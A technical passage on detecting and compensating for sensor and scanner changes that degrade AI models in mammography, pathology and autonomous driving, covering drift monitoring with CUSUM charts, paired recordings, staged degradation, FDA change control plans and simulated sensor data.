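Thick slices do more harm than noise because they mix a nodule with the lung tissue above and below it. A nodule 3 mm tall keeps at most 60% of its contrast in a 5 mm slice. Random noise brightens some points and darkens others, so on average the nodule keeps its brightness and shape. A hospital that uses this detector should therefore rank 5 mm scans above low-dose scans on its list.

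The test is too small to support finer distinctions, since a difference of four or five nodules could be due to chance. Simulated changes can also be larger or smaller than real ones, as the CT kernel study found. The starting sensitivity is suspiciously low too. Soliman treats the scans as external to the detector's training data, but the detector was trained on LUNA16, which comes from the same archive as the 21 scans. Its training data may include some of them, in which case it should have found far more than 45% of the nodules. A fault in the test set-up may explain some of the misses.

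### Clues to changes that nobody listed

Even a careful list will leave out some changes. Equipment suppliers publish notes about new software versions, but Mackenzie and colleagues warn that these are not always comprehensive. For Hologic's version 1.10.0.412, they list a higher dose for breasts up to 50 mm thick and optional changes to the display of implants and the edge of the breast. They say this version raised the recall rate in Aberdeen and describe the upgrade as a change in sharpness, but their list does not mention sharpness. The Aberdeen researchers had reported a move from version 1.7 to 1.8, so the version number is also uncertain. A hospital should therefore test its model whenever it is notified of an update, even if the listed changes seem irrelevant.

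File headers can reveal an update that nobody announced. A simple program could read the header of every incoming image and raise an alert when a new machine, version or setting appears. But headers can be incomplete or wrong. In *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, 7,134 images had bright areas caused by an implant or another medical device, but the header listed an implant for only 2,916 of them (40.9%). Some of the others may show pacemakers, for which the implant field is rightly empty, so the true error rate is unknown. Headers can also miss a change. Soliman found the same kernel label on CT images made by two different methods.

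Regular images of a test object, such as the phantom in the UK audit, can reveal changes that the header does not record. Because the phantom stays the same, *Devising a deep neural network based mammography phantom image filtering algorithm* treats a change in its image as a sign that part of the imaging chain has fallen below standard. Staff have to use the same phantom each time because copies differ, as *Inter-phantom variability in digital mammography* examines. One UK physics department typically tests each machine every six months, so a change could go undetected for that long. Imaging the phantom after every service visit would reveal changes sooner. However, some processing affects phantoms and breasts differently, so phantom images may not show how a change affects breast images. A robotaxi company could run a similar check by parking each car in front of the same board at its depot.

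Developers can also monitor the statistics of incoming data, such as average brightness, noise and sharpness. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes one study that tracked how far recent audio recordings differed from earlier ones in COVID-19 datasets. Another study applied the same method to medical images and detected when other X-rays appeared among chest X-rays, which is a much larger difference than most software upgrades cause.

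These checks need no diagnoses, but an unusual input isn't necessarily harmful. Fresh snow changes nearly every image from a car's camera, yet it may make pedestrians easier to detect. An alarm about the inputs is therefore a reason to test the model, but it doesn't prove the model has become worse.

### Adding up small deviations

A model's output gives more direct evidence than its input, and a hospital can see the share of people the model flags on the same day. However, that share also varies by chance. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal to use statistical process control, a method from manufacturing that sets limits on normal variation. If a hospital checks each day's share against these limits separately, it can miss a small but lasting shift for a long time.

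The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, detects such shifts by adding up the deviations. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it for industrial quality control in 1954. It keeps one running total for rises and another for falls:

S_high(i) = max(0, S_high(i − 1) + x_i − μ₀ − K)

S_low(i) = max(0, S_low(i − 1) + μ₀ − x_i − K)

Here x_i is the value on day i, μ₀ is its normal average, and K is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart raises an alarm when either total exceeds a limit H. Common choices are K = 0.5σ and H = 4σ, where σ is the normal day-to-day standard deviation.

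Suppose a hospital screens 100 women a day and its model normally flags 10% of them, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Then K is 1.5 and H is 12. If an upgrade raises the average to 14.5%, the upper total grows by about 3 a day and passes 12 on the fifth day. A single day at 19% adds only 7.5, and the total then shrinks by about 1.5 on each normal day.

Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, tested the chart on mammograms. Several of them worked for the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. They ran the winning model from a cancer-detection competition on examinations of 12,800 women without cancer. Each simulated run had 60 days with 100 original examinations a day, followed by 60 days in which a filter removed noise from the images. The filter raised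 the model's average specificity from 83.7% to 87.6%, a shift of about 1.6 standard deviations. The table gives the averages from 1,000 runs.

| K | H | Delay before detection | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 4σ | 3.1 days | 285 days |
| 0.5σ | 5σ | 4.1 days | 990 days |
| 1σ | 4σ | 7.1 days | 14,979 days |
| 1σ | 5σ | 8.9 days | no false alarms |

Higher settings reduce false alarms but delay detection. The figure of 14,979 days is very uncertain. The runs contained at most 60,000 days in total before the change, so the figure must be based on about four false alarms.

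Smaller shifts take much longer to detect. When Prathapan and colleagues simulated a fall of 0.6 standard deviations, the delay was 26.5 days with K = 0.6σ and H = 4σ, but 424 days with K = 1σ and H = 5σ. The higher allowance (K) was larger than the shift, so the total kept falling back towards zero until a chance run of low values triggered the alarm.

In the mammogram test, the alarm went off after specificity rose, an apparent improvement. But a filter that removes noise might also remove specks of calcium that reveal a cancer, and the test contained no cancers, so it can't show whether sensitivity fell. A CUSUM alarm means only that something has changed, and a hospital still has to find out whether the change is harmful.

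A real hospital would probably have more trouble than the simulation suggests. Prathapan and colleagues drew every day's examinations at random from one pool, whereas Kelly and colleagues found that the mix of cases in Google's live deployment varied substantially from week to week. The chart also needs an initial period when the model works properly. In Aberdeen, Mia's preset threshold was wrong from the start, so a chart begun then would have had an excessive number of flags as its baseline.

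*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) proposes a CUSUM chart that detects when a model's predicted probabilities no longer match the observed outcomes. This is closer to what a hospital wants to know, but the chart requires those outcomes, and in screening they arrive late.

### Why missed cancers take longest to detect

A sample-size calculation shows how much longer a hospital has to wait for evidence of missed cancers. Suppose it compares the periods before and after an upgrade, accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change from p₁ to p₂. The number of cases it needs in each period is roughly

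n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The recall rate is calculated from all women screened, but sensitivity is calculated only from those with cancer, about eight per 1,000 screened. The last column uses Aberdeen's screening rate of about 1,550 women a month.

| Change | Cases needed in each period | Women screened in each period | Time after the upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
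| Recall rate rises from 10% to 30% | 60 women | 60 | a day or two |
| Recall rate rises from 10% to 12% | 3,800 women | 3,800 | 2½ months |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% | 200 cancers | 25,000 | 16 months |

A hospital would therefore notice a tripling of the recall rate, as in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, almost at once. Detecting the fall in sensitivity would require data from about 400 times as many women, and the model would miss about 20 additional cancers while the hospital collected them. If years of earlier data had established the old sensitivity precisely, the hospital would need only about 85 cancers from the new period. Finding that many would still mean screening 10,700 women, which would take seven months in Aberdeen.

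Even then, the hospital would not know about the cancers that both the model and the radiologists had missed. Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months to count such cancers. With 16 months of screening and 39 months of follow-up, a full comparison would not be ready until more than four and a half years after the upgrade.

These figures are for a single planned comparison. A hospital that repeated the test every day would eventually get a "significant" result by chance, so a CUSUM chart is better for continuous monitoring.

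Similarly, a driver notices when the car brakes for no reason, but the software's failure to detect a pedestrian may go unnoticed unless there is a collision or someone reviews the recording.

Hospitals can shorten the wait by pooling their results, provided their inventories show that they use the same machine, software and settings. Ten programmes the size of Aberdeen's could screen 25,000 women in about seven weeks, although they would still have to wait until the cancers that everyone had missed were diagnosed.

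## Recording real data from new and degraded sensors

The most direct way to fill a known gap in the development data is to record with the missing sensors or in the missing conditions. Paired recordings are often the most useful. In these, a team records the same slide, patient or road with two sensors, or with one sensor in two conditions.

### Why pairs need fewer recordings

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a new scanner raises a model's scores. Scores usually differ much more from one patient to another than between two scans of the same patient. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores across patients, and ρ the correlation between a patient's scores on the two scanners. With n scans on each scanner, the variance of the measured shift is

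2σ²/n for different patients, and 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n for the same patients.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1σ, the hospital needs about 1,570 patients per scanner if it scans different patients on each. If it scans the same patients on both and ρ is 0.95, it needs about 80.

Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *SCORPION*, saw the same advantage in images of stained tissue. They scanned 48 slides on five scanners and cut ten matching regions from each slide, which gave 2,400 images. When they plotted the colours and learned features of all the images together, the images from different scanners overlapped too much to tell apart, because differences between pieces of tissue masked the differences between scanners. When they subtracted the values of the matching image from one reference scanner from each image's own values, the features formed a separate group for each scanner, and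 so did the colours for all but one.

Without paired scans of the same samples, the effect of the scanner is hard to separate from differences between the samples. In *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, Aubreville (2021) found that detectors of dividing cells had an average F1 score of 0.683 on images from the scanner used for their training data, and 0.325 on images from another scanner. As Ryu and colleagues point out, the dataset of 200 tumours had no paired scans, so differences between the tumours may explain part of the drop.

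Paired recordings also need less labelling because they can share labels. If a pathologist outlines a tumour on one of five scans of the same tissue, software can align the scans and copy the outline to the other four. An annotator's label for a pedestrian in a clean camera's image can also be used for the image from a muddy camera beside it.

This works only if the recordings line up. If the cameras are 10 cm apart, a pedestrian half a metre wide shifts against the distant background by a fifth of her width between the two images, however far away she is. A developer who knows her distance can correct for this by storing the label as a 3D position and projecting it into each image.

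A carried-over label can also be accurate but unsuitable for training. If mud completely hides the pedestrian, a developer needs the box from the clean camera to count the detector's misses, but the training label should be "view blocked".

Paired recordings also don't add variety to the samples. Ryu's 2,400 images come from only 48 slides, so a model can learn a lot from them about five scanners but little about the range of human cancers.

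### Tissue slides on several scanners

Glass slides suit paired recording because the tissue doesn't move and a second scan doesn't harm the patient. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) used five machines to scan each of 384 breast-tumour slides from a Stockholm hospital, one slide per patient, which gave 1,920 images. Two of the machines were the same Hamamatsu model, so the team could see how much two scanners of one model differ.

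They used the collection to compare 14 networks that turn slides into lists of numbers. In one test, they used each network's numbers for a slide from one scanner to find the same slide among all 384 from another. Between a Grundium and a Philips scanner, one of the best networks succeeded for 81.8% of slides and the worst for 25.8%. Between the two Hamamatsu scanners, all the networks were nearly perfect.

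The team then trained models on other slides to predict tumour grade and three routine biomarkers. The AUC was mostly similar on all five scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted between them. A threshold chosen for one scanner would therefore give a different sensitivity on another, as happened with the mammography machines. Differences between patients can't explain the shift here, because the patients were the same for every scanner.

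Paired recordings also need careful analysis. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, a study of a lung-cancer test, reports AUCs of 0.870, 0.877 and 0.884 on three scanners, based on 294, 241 and 259 slides. Only 224 slides were scanned on all three, so the small differences may reflect which slides are missing. The researchers also calculated the correlation between a slide's scores on different scanners. But if a new scanner added 0.1 to every score, the correlation would still be perfect, even though the threshold set on the old scanner would be wrong. The average difference between paired scores would reveal this shift.

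Some tests don't require diagnoses. Ryu and colleagues had a model outline cancer and the tissue around it, then measured how closely its outlines agreed when only the scanner changed. On a scale where 100 means identical outlines, agreement averaged 84.9 over the ten pairs of scanners but was only 75.6 for the worst pair. Training with altered colours and a penalty for inconsistent outlines raised these figures to 90.3 and 85.4. However, high agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. When the researchers made the penalty too strong, the model became worse at finding cancer, because trivial outlines that were the same on every scanner could satisfy the penalty.

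Paired slides can also be used to train a network to ignore differences between scanners. PLISM, a public collection, contains images of thin slices from a block of 46 human tissue types. Its makers stained the slices in 13 ways and scanned each on seven machines, producing 91 images that line up at 16,278 locations. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* used these images to train seven networks to match each location in one image to the same location in another.

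The researchers kept two scanners and three stains out of the training. In tests involving these, the networks had to pick the right location from 256 candidates. Their success rates rose from 75–98% to over 99% when only the scanner differed, and from 56–83% to 88–93% when the stain differed. Some of the remaining errors may come from imperfect pairs, because each stain needs its own slice and neighbouring slices do not contain exactly the same cells. The test reused locations from the training data, so it doesn't show how well the networks match new tissue. On separate medical tasks, the predicted probabilities of several networks became less accurate, although most other results improved.

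A collection much smaller than PLISM can still be useful. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* used only 54 specimens, scanned on six machines, to train its penalty for scanner differences, and kept 224 for testing.

Most of the work is in handling the slides. For *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, researchers scanned 1,152 slides on five machines. They lost three more to broken glass and restained 39 because the colour was too weak. They then had to rescan those 39 on the first two machines, because otherwise the comparison would have mixed the effect of fresh stain with the effect of the scanner.

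Adding a scanner's images to the training data will not always make a model perform as well on that scanner as on others. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), every model performed worst on the same scanner, even though its images were in the training data. The researchers suspected that some scanners produce images that are inherently better suited to the task.

Results from one paired collection may not carry over to another. CONCHv1.5 was among the most consistent networks in the Stockholm test, but in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* it noticeably lost accuracy when the training slides came from a different make of scanner than the test slides. That study used 112 sarcoma and similar cases scanned on three machines. A laboratory should therefore test a model on its own scanners and task.

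### Patients and the problem of a second dose

A second mammogram would expose a woman to more X-rays without benefiting her, so hospitals can rarely image the same woman on two machines the way laboratories scan the same slide on two scanners. If only the image processing changes, a hospital can save the unprocessed image and run both versions of the software on it, but testing a new detector or X-ray tube requires a new exposure.

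A test object, or phantom, can take any number of exposures, and its maker knows what it contains. But the same copy has to travel from machine to machine, and staff may set up each machine differently for it than for patients. In the UK audit by Mackenzie and colleagues, none of the phantom images came from Hologic's curved compression paddles, although hospitals probably use these paddles on patients. A phantom can show that a new machine makes sharper images, but not how many cancers a model will miss.

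MRI uses no X-rays, so volunteers can travel between sites and be scanned on each machine. Yamashita and colleagues (2019, *PLOS Biology*) scanned nine healthy people at 12 sites to measure brain activity. Because the same people visited every site, the team could separate the effect of the equipment from differences between the sites' usual participants. It then reduced the equipment's effect by 29%. Such a study requires travel and scanner time, and scans of healthy volunteers can't show how a tumour looks on a new machine.

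Screening programmes produce looser pairs at no extra cost. A woman may have one mammogram on the old machine and her next, a few years later, on the new one. Her breasts will have changed in the meantime, but women who used the same machine both times show how much scores change with time alone. If scores rise by 0.02 in that group and by 0.12 in women who switched machines, the new machine probably accounts for about 0.10.

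A hospital with several machines can also replace them one at a time and run old and new side by side. If staff send each woman to whichever room is free, the two groups should be similar, although the hospital needs far more women than it would with true pairs. The hospital should plan the overlap before the engineers arrive, because Mackenzie and colleagues point out that some software upgrades can't be reversed. If each machine screens 1,000 women during the overlap, the hospital can detect a large change in the share of women flagged. But each group will include only about eight women with cancer, too few to measure sensitivity.

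Silent running provides the same information after the old machine is gone. The hospital records each new image, the model's score and the radiologists' decision, and adds the diagnoses when they arrive. After only two weeks of silent running, Google's team found that its model flagged too many women. The hospital pays for the connection, computing and staff time, and because radiologists don't see the model's output, it doesn't learn how they would react to it.

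A single hospital usually collects enough cases to adjust a threshold, as in Aberdeen, but Mackenzie and colleagues doubt that one hospital will have enough labelled cases to retrain a model. Developers who need to retrain will have to combine images from many hospitals.

### The same roads in good and bad weather

*ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) illustrates why driving data should be recorded in pairs. The paper tests lidar detectors on snowy recordings from CADC, a Canadian dataset. A detector trained on clear-weather recordings from KITTI, a German dataset, had four scores for cars, ranging from 6.8 to 18.4. Adding CADC recordings to the training data raised the scores to between 32.6 and 45.8, and training on CADC alone raised them to between 47.9 and 56.9.

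The paper attributes the low scores to snow, but CADC's lidar also has 32 beams to KITTI's 64, and the two datasets were recorded on different continents. The extra training data therefore exposed the detector to a new lidar and new streets as well as to snow.

In *How Hard is Snow?* (2025), Tang, Sedwards and colleagues built CADC+, a collection meant to remove most of these other differences. Its snowy half is the original CADC, recorded around Waterloo, Ontario, on three days in March 2018 and February 2019. According to the *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020), CADC has 75 sequences and covers just over 20 km. Tang and colleagues paired 74 of these sequences with clear-weather ones recorded in the same season, on similar roads, with the same type of vehicle and sensors.

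Because the labelling budget was small, the thesis behind the collection, *CADC++*, introduced software that follows each object through a sequence and labels it automatically. The pairs allowed snow to be studied with the same lidar in the same city. Tang and colleagues report that, in early tests, snow acted partly as noise and partly as a distinct kind of scene. Training on more snowy data can help a detector learn that kind of scene, but it can't recover what the noise has hidden.

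The recordings in each pair match less closely than scans of the same slide. The traffic is similar but not identical, so a box drawn around a car in the clear-weather recording can't be reused for the snowy one. The recordings also include only a few kinds of snow, because they were made over three days in one region.

*ACDC* (2021), an older collection that researchers still use, has 4,006 images of streets at night and in fog, rain and snow, divided about equally, according to *ICM* (2026). Each is paired with an image of the same place on a clear day. Annotators drafted labels from the bad image, then used the clear one to work out what they had not been able to see. They also produced a mask of areas whose content remained uncertain. The clear image can reveal a hidden kerb or building, but not a pedestrian who was there only in the fog.

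ACDC includes only the parts of its recordings where the bad conditions were intense, so it is a demanding test but a poor basis for estimating how a detector performs in light fog.

Labels also need to come from a source that the weather doesn't affect. *Boreas Road Trip* (2026) contains 643 km of driving, with each route repeated about six times. It determines the vehicle's true position from satellite and inertial measurements, without using the camera, lidar or radar data under test, so snow that degrades the lidar data doesn't corrupt the position that researchers check it against.

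Even careful teams cannot always repeat a route. *FoMo* (2026) describes 12 trips that a robot made through a Quebec forest over a year. The robot completed only one route on all 12 trips, a simple loop of about 300 metres. On another route, deep snow forced it onto a different path. The robot also ran on tracks in winter and on wheels afterwards, so its motion changed with the season.

Planning the combinations can prevent some of these gaps in a small collection. The dataset behind *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) pairs each of four route types with each of six weather and lighting conditions. One extra recording in good light brings the total to 25 scenarios, each recorded by five cameras. Covering snow at night would still require another set of recordings.

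### Degrading a sensor on purpose

Waiting for bad weather or a dirty lens takes time, so some teams create the conditions themselves. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) used a Virginia test track that can produce artificial rain to record 1,231 images of a red car and a dummy pedestrian, at distances from 4 to 250 metres and in rain of 64 millimetres an hour. Annotators outlined both objects by hand. They knew what was on the track, so they were unlikely to miss the dummy even when rain blurred it.

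The fixed distances and controlled rain let the team measure how far away a detector could still find each object reliably. The collection includes a dry day, a rainy day, and rainy nights with and without streetlights, but no dry night, so nobody can tell how much of the loss at night comes from rain and how much from darkness. The team also used only one car and one dummy, so the results provide little evidence about cyclists or people in dark clothing.

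The best-known collection of dirty-lens images is part of WoodScape, a dataset that the car-parts supplier Valeo helped to create. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* calls it the first published soiling dataset. The images come from wide-angle cameras around a car, and researchers used the outlines of the dirt to train software to recognise a dirty lens. *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (2025) copied the dirt patterns onto clean driving images. WoodScape does not pair each dirty image with a clean one, as the newer CLP collection does, so it can't show which objects the dirt has hidden.

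Another way to obtain pairs is to put two lenses side by side. In *I Can See Clearly Now*, Porav, Bruls and Newman (2019) kept one lens of a stereo camera dry and let real water droplets cover the other while a car drove. Both lenses recorded the same traffic at the same moment, which would not be possible with two separate drives. They used the pairs to train a network to remove droplets from images. The method needs a special housing, and the two lenses never have exactly the same view.

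If the scene in a climate chamber stays still, a dry scan shows where the solid surfaces are, and most points elsewhere in a scan made in rain or fog must come from the weather. *LiSnowNet* (2022) describes a lidar collection from a chamber with artificial rain and fog, in which every point is labeled "clear", "rain" or "fog". Such labels are much harder to produce outdoors. The same paper lists 32,754 snowy scans in CADC, which has no labels for individual points, but only 1,828 in WADS, which has them.

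Some faults take little effort to stage. A team can unplug a camera, repeat its last image or delay its data, and keep the existing labels because the scene hasn't changed. The sun's position is predictable, so a driver can take the same street when the sun is low ahead and again when it is high, using lidar to help label objects in the glare. Teams should record heavier soiling on a closed track. Staged dirt may look different from the dirt that a winter of driving leaves on a lens, so a team should compare it with lenses that got dirty on the road.

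### Recordings that cars and clinics already make

Cars in a large fleet encounter rare conditions every day but can't send all their video to the company. Software in each car saves only a short clip when a trigger fires, for example when the camera and radar readings don't match or the driver brakes while the system is steering.

In June 2021, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, told a research workshop that the company had used 221 such triggers to prepare its switch to cameras alone. After seven rounds of silent running, it had a million ten-second clips containing six billion labelled objects. Software produced many of the labels afterwards. It could use later frames, in which a distant car was closer, and radar data from cars that had radar, so the old sensor could help label data for the camera-only system that replaced it.

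These are Tesla's own figures, and they do not include how many clips showed glare, fog or dust, a question NHTSA asked five years later. A trigger fires only if something in the car detects a problem. If fog hides a stopped lorry from every sensor and the driver doesn't react, the car saves no clip. The reason for a trigger can also be unclear, since a driver may brake for a pedestrian the system missed or after missing a turning. Developers therefore also need clips chosen at random, which can include unnoticed failures and show how common each condition is.

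Clinics make useful recordings that they normally throw away. When staff at the Indian eye-screening sites retook a poor photograph, they produced a pair of images of the same eye, taken minutes apart. The grade of the good photograph also applies to the bad one, and saving both requires little more than storage. The pairs leave out eyes that staff never managed to photograph well, so a specialist would have to examine those patients to provide a label.

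A quality filter can also distort a comparison between scanners. Thiringer and colleagues removed blurred parts of the slides from their training data, but not from the Stockholm scans. For some slides, the filter removed very different amounts depending on the scanner, so the five images of the same slide would no longer have shown the same tissue.

### A plan for replacing a fleet's cameras

Suppose a company runs 1,000 robotaxis in one city and wants to replace the front camera with a sharper one that has a wider view. The company fits both cameras to 20 cars, and each car drives eight hours a day for eight weeks. The old system controls the cars while the new one only records data or runs in the background.

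In the first four weeks, the cars save one pair of images every ten seconds. Annotators check 20,000 pairs, spread across districts and times of day. If correcting a label carried over from the old camera takes 3 minutes and labelling an image from scratch takes 12 minutes, pairing cuts the work from 4,000 hours to 1,000.

Over the next four weeks, the new system runs silently in districts the company kept out of the training data. If the two systems disagree about a nearby person or vehicle once every two hours, reviewers receive 2,240 clips. They also review 2,000 random clips, because both systems may miss the same pedestrian. Each clip takes five minutes to review.

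On a test track, another team stages four kinds of sensor dirt at three levels, by day and by night. It records 50 scenes with a dummy pedestrian for each of the 24 combinations, at five minutes a scene.

| Step | Recordings | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Both cameras, weeks 1 to 4 | 1.6 million pairs, of which annotators check 20,000 | 1,000 hours |
| Silent running, weeks 5 to 8 | 2,240 disagreements and 2,000 random clips | 353 hours |
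| Staged dirt | 1,200 scenes | 100 hours on the track |
| Use in all 1,000 cars | up to 5,000 triggered clips and 1,000 random clips a day | depends on how many clips people review |

If the new system finds the dummy in all 50 scenes of a combination, its miss rate for that combination is below 6% with 95% confidence. In the dirtiest scenes, the dummy may be invisible, and the system passes if it reports that its view is blocked.

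Annotators have to check the old labels against the new image, not just copy them. The sharper camera will show distant pedestrians that the old one could not, and copied labels would train the detector to ignore those pedestrians. The old labels also don't cover the edges of the wider view.

After the switch, each car sends up to five triggered clips and one random clip a day. If something obstructs the view in 0.1% of driving, the fleet's random clips will include about one obstructed view a day. A few months of these clips will be enough to estimate how common the problem is, but training will depend on the triggered and staged recordings.

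The plan's main weakness is that its eight weeks in spring include no road salt, frost or low winter sun. The company could fit the 20 cars with both cameras the winter before, or keep some old cameras in service until the new system has been through a winter.

### Agreeing on the data before the scanner arrives

A robotaxi company can largely set its own schedule, but a medical-software company may need a new regulatory review before it changes its product. In the United States, a company can avoid that extra review with a predetermined change control plan. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the planned change and the tests it must pass in advance, usually when it reviews the product itself. If the company follows the plan, it can release the update without another submission.

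The FDA published its final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. In a plan, the company describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The protocol covers data collection, retraining, performance tests and the release of the update. The changes must keep the product within its intended use. Under the guidance, a plan may cover new sources of the same type of input, so a new mammography machine could qualify if the plan describes it specifically enough.

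For example, a company might plan to support new mammography machines by changing only the threshold. Its protocol could require images from at least three hospitals, with 100 cancers to set the threshold and another 200 to test it. If the product finds 180 of those 200, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 85% to 94%. The plan could allow release only if the lower end is above 80% and specificity is at least 88%. The company would also have to specify how long to wait before counting a woman as healthy.

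At eight cancers per 1,000 women, collecting images of 300 cancers takes about 37,500 examinations on the new machine. Ten programmes the size of Aberdeen's would need about ten weeks to do that many if all their machines were new, and much longer if only a few were. The company can sign agreements with hospitals early, but it can't collect the images until the machine is installed.

Setting the rules in advance also prevents a company from choosing the most flattering comparison afterwards. Researchers also set rules in advance. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, the protocol for a study of prostate biopsies, specifies 287 slides scanned on five machines and 503 scanned on two. It also commits the team to reporting the percentage of slides on which the system's answer changes with the scanner.

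If the product fails its test on the new machine, the company can't use the plan to release the update. It may have to retrain the network, which will probably require a new submission if the plan covers only threshold changes. Even with a plan, a manufacturer can upgrade a hospital's mammography machine long before the AI company has collected its 300 cancers, and the hospital has to decide whether to keep using the model in the meantime.

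## Producing the missing data from existing recordings

Developers who lack data from a new or degraded sensor can alter existing recordings to resemble its output, often keeping the original labels. An AI company waiting for images of 300 cancers from a new mammography machine still has thousands of images from the old one, and a car maker that changes its cameras has years of labelled video from the previous ones.

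Data produced this way is more trustworthy when a real sensor recorded more of it. Researchers at Zoox produced late camera data by combining lidar scans with real images from the wrong moment, so only the timing was artificial. Software has to generate part of the recording to imitate mud, a new lens or a lower camera position.

### Adding dirt to clean images

The simplest method adds damage to a clean, labelled image with a fixed procedure. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) does this to the camera images of nuScenes. To imitate dirt, the software divides each image into a 10 × 10 grid and places patches at random in every cell. The patches are stronger where the image is bright, because dirt stands out more there. Dirt and blurred water each come in three strengths, and the collection also includes scratches and patterns based on WoodScape's dirty lenses. This method can produce any number of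 dirty images with little effort, but the patches have only the shapes, edges and spacing that the programmers chose.

A network can learn more realistic patterns from real dirt. Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Get Dirty*, most of whom had worked at Valeo, trained one on clean and dirty images that did not have to show the same scenes. It turns a clean image into a dirty one at a quarter of the original width and height. A second network then marks the dirt, giving each pixel a value m from 0 (clean) to 1 (opaque). The software softens the edges of the marked area, as a real lens would, and enlarges everything to full size. The final image is

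new image = (1 − m) × clean image + m × dirty image

If m is 0.6, a pixel of brightness 200 behind mud of brightness 50 becomes 110. The formula leaves clean areas as the camera recorded them, which matters because the first network tends to alter the whole image. The values of m also label where the lens is dirty. The method suits mud better than water droplets, which distort the view instead of covering it.

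The researchers trained a network to outline dirt and tested it on 2,000 real images.

| Training images | Score on real dirty images |
|---|---|
| 8,000 generated | 47.41% |
| 8,000 real | 73.95% |
| 8,000 real and 8,000 altered copies (flipped or with changed contrast) | about 78% |
| 8,000 real and 8,000 generated | 91.71% |

The generated images were a poor replacement for real ones but a very good supplement. The generator could rearrange the kinds of dirt it had learned into new patterns, which helped far more than flipping the real images did. The scores themselves may be too high. Drivers soiled the lenses and then drove around for a while, so the same splash could appear in many frames, and later researchers found leakage between the training and test images in WoodScape. (The paper also calls the score "accuracy" in one place and mIoU in another.)

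A second experiment is weaker evidence about real roads. A network that labels every pixel of a street scene had an mIoU of 56.6 on clean images and 34.8 on artificially dirty ones. After training on artificially dirty images, it scored 48.2 on dirty images and 52.1 on clean ones. The same generator made the dirt for both training and testing, so the gain on dirty images may not carry over to real mud. The labels also included what lay behind the dirt, so training rewarded the network for guessing. Uřičář and colleagues found that it could often fill in the hidden areas, but less reliably than it labelled a clear view.

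### Simulating how the sensor works

Developers can calculate how an effect arises instead of imitating its appearance. They start with a scene whose shapes, distances and materials they know, then trace the light through a model of the sensor to produce a simulated recording. Errors usually come from parts of the sensor missing from the model and from incorrect settings.

Driving simulators often leave out the lens, according to *SOLAS* (2025), which traces rays through a simple two-element lens to degrade computer-generated fisheye images. Adding a new lens to a real photograph is harder because the photograph already contains the old lens's blur. If both blurs are bell-shaped, with a width of 1 pixel for the old lens and 1.5 for the new one, software has to add a blur of √(1.5² − 1²) ≈ 1.1 pixels. If the new lens is sharper, with a blur width of 0.7 pixels, software instead has to restore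 detail that the old lens removed.

The same is true of lidar. Deleting every second beam turns a 128-beam scan into an approximate 64-beam scan, but turning a 64-beam scan into a 128-beam scan requires inventing points. Developers can therefore use old recordings to simulate a worse sensor more reliably than a better one, but companies usually replace sensors to get better ones.

*VisionSIM* (Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026) is a simulator for ordinary cameras, lidars, thermal cameras and several rarer sensors. It renders a clean scene, then applies a separate model of each sensor, so developers can change a sensor's settings without rendering the scene again.

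To find out whether real captures could make a model more accurate, the team fitted one to a commercial lidar that detects single photons. This lidar records a histogram of photon arrival times for each point in its view, and the histogram's peak gives the distance. The simulator calculates the expected rate of photons at time t as

λ(t) = (T ∗ g)(t) + λ_ambient

Here T is the light that the scene would return from an instantaneous flash, g is the shape of the lidar's actual pulse, and ∗ is convolution, which spreads T out by g. λ_ambient is the background light. The simulator draws random photon counts from this rate and then accounts for dead time, the roughly 11 nanoseconds after each detection when the detector cannot register another photon. In 11 nanoseconds, light travels 1.65 metres and back. Early photons from a very bright object can therefore block later ones and make the object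 seem closer than it is.

The team first assumed that g was a single sharp spike, then adjusted it step by step until the simulated histograms matched real ones from a plain tarpaulin. It also measured how the lidar's optics scattered light at 49 positions in the image. Finally, it recorded a reflective stop sign in the laboratory, rebuilt the scene in software and compared the two. Including the pulse shape, dead time and scattered light reduced the root-mean-square depth error by about 1.53 metres and reproduced the false points around the sign.

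This is good evidence that fitting a model to a real device can remove large errors, but it comes from one device and very few scenes. The researchers set the reflectivity of the sign and tarpaulin by hand, and the error they report depends on how much of the tarpaulin they include. They also compared simulated and real output for four other sensors. For an event camera, which records only changes in brightness, the simulated event count was within 6% of the real count, though the simulated events could have been in the wrong places. For a depth camera that measures the phase of returning light, the simulation had an average phase error of 0.13 radians. The researchers convert this to 5.3 cm, but at the stated frequency of 40 MHz it corresponds to about 7.8 cm.

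VisionSIM keeps the scene and the sensor separate, so developers can also feed it existing datasets. Jungerman and colleagues converted high-speed video into the output of a single-photon camera, and a drive from the CARLA simulator into raw lidar histograms. In the converted drive, a pedestrian's sideways movement smeared the histograms and caused depth errors of more than 3 metres. A simulator that treats lidar as a perfect range-finder would not have reproduced these errors. The drive was itself simulated, so there is no real lidar recording to check the result against.

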